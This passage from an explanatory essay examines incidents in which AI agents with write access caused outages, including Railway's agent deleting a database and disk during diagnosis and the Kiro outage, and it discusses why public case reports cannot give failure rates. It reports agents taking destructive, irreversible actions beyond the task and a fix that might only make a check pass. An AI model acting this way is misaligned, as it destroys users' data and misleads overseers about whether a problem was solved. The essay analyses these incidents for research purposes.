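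*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's support forum, describes a case closer to incident response, in which a user asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. An empty database accepts connections, so a check for the original error might have passed.

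This account is much weaker than the other two. The post doesn't include the agent's diagnosis, and nobody replied to it, though its status later changed to "solved". Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway's agent submits all destructive operations to the user for review. Railway may have added that safeguard after the incident, it may have failed, or the user may have approved the change without realizing what it would delete.

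### A larger outage without a language model

Software with write access caused serious outages before anyone added language models to it. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro outage, a failure at AWS disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services for 15 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The Kiro outage lasted about as long but affected far fewer people.

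This comparison supports part of Amazon's defence, since a company with no AI agents could still have outages caused by automated changes. Amazon goes further and says the Kiro problem could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Anyone could have had the excess permissions, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, whereas an agent can come up with the step during the repair.

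The two kinds of failure also call for different corrections. Engineers who find a bug in ordinary automation can change the code and test whether the same conditions still trigger it. If an agent deletes the wrong volume, they can add an instruction about volumes, but the agent may later make a related mistake with a database. Limits on permissions and a delay before permanent deletion protect against both mistakes and against many bugs in ordinary automation.

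### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

Public reports can't establish how often AI agents cause harm, because they cover only some of the harmful actions and give almost no information about how many actions agents took in total. For example, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The failure rate would be about 0.2% if those cases came from 100,000 actions, but about 0.00002% if they came from a billion. Cyera sells products that protect companies from AI agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

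News reports can also make the safer option look more dangerous. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes and harm a service in 10 of them, while people make 100,000 changes and do harm in 200. The agents' failure rate is 0.1% and the people's is 0.2%. If journalists report half of the agents' failures and one in a hundred of the people's, the public will hear about five failures by agents and two by people. These numbers are invented, but an agent that deletes a database is more newsworthy than an engineer who does the same.

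Selective reporting can also hide incidents. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public post-mortem. The public learned about Kiro because employees spoke to the FT, and about PocketOS because its founder was angry enough to post about it. Other companies may have had similar incidents that never became public because their employees or founders kept quiet.

Wrong explanations are even less likely to appear in incident reports than wrong actions. STRATUS often repaired test systems after a wrong diagnosis, and when that happens in production, there may be no failure to report.

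Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes at least two AWS outages to "unauthorized" changes by Kiro. The FT's sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and they linked the second incident to Amazon Q Developer rather than Kiro. Amazon denies that the second incident affected AWS.

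The people who describe an incident usually have something at stake. Amazon sells AI agents to its customers, Crane had contacted a lawyer when he wrote his post, and Railway's account of the deletion also promotes its tools for agents. Their accounts may still be true, but a statement such as "user error, not AI" is partly a claim about who should take the blame, so a researcher who sorts incidents by cause shouldn't simply copy it.

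Amazon also told the FT that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is well placed to check, because it says it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers, and so should have a much fuller list of failures than the public does. It could use that list and its records of changes to compare how often changes fail when made by people, by people following an agent's advice, and by agents alone. The changes compared would have to be similar, because agents that are given only easy repairs will rarely fail.
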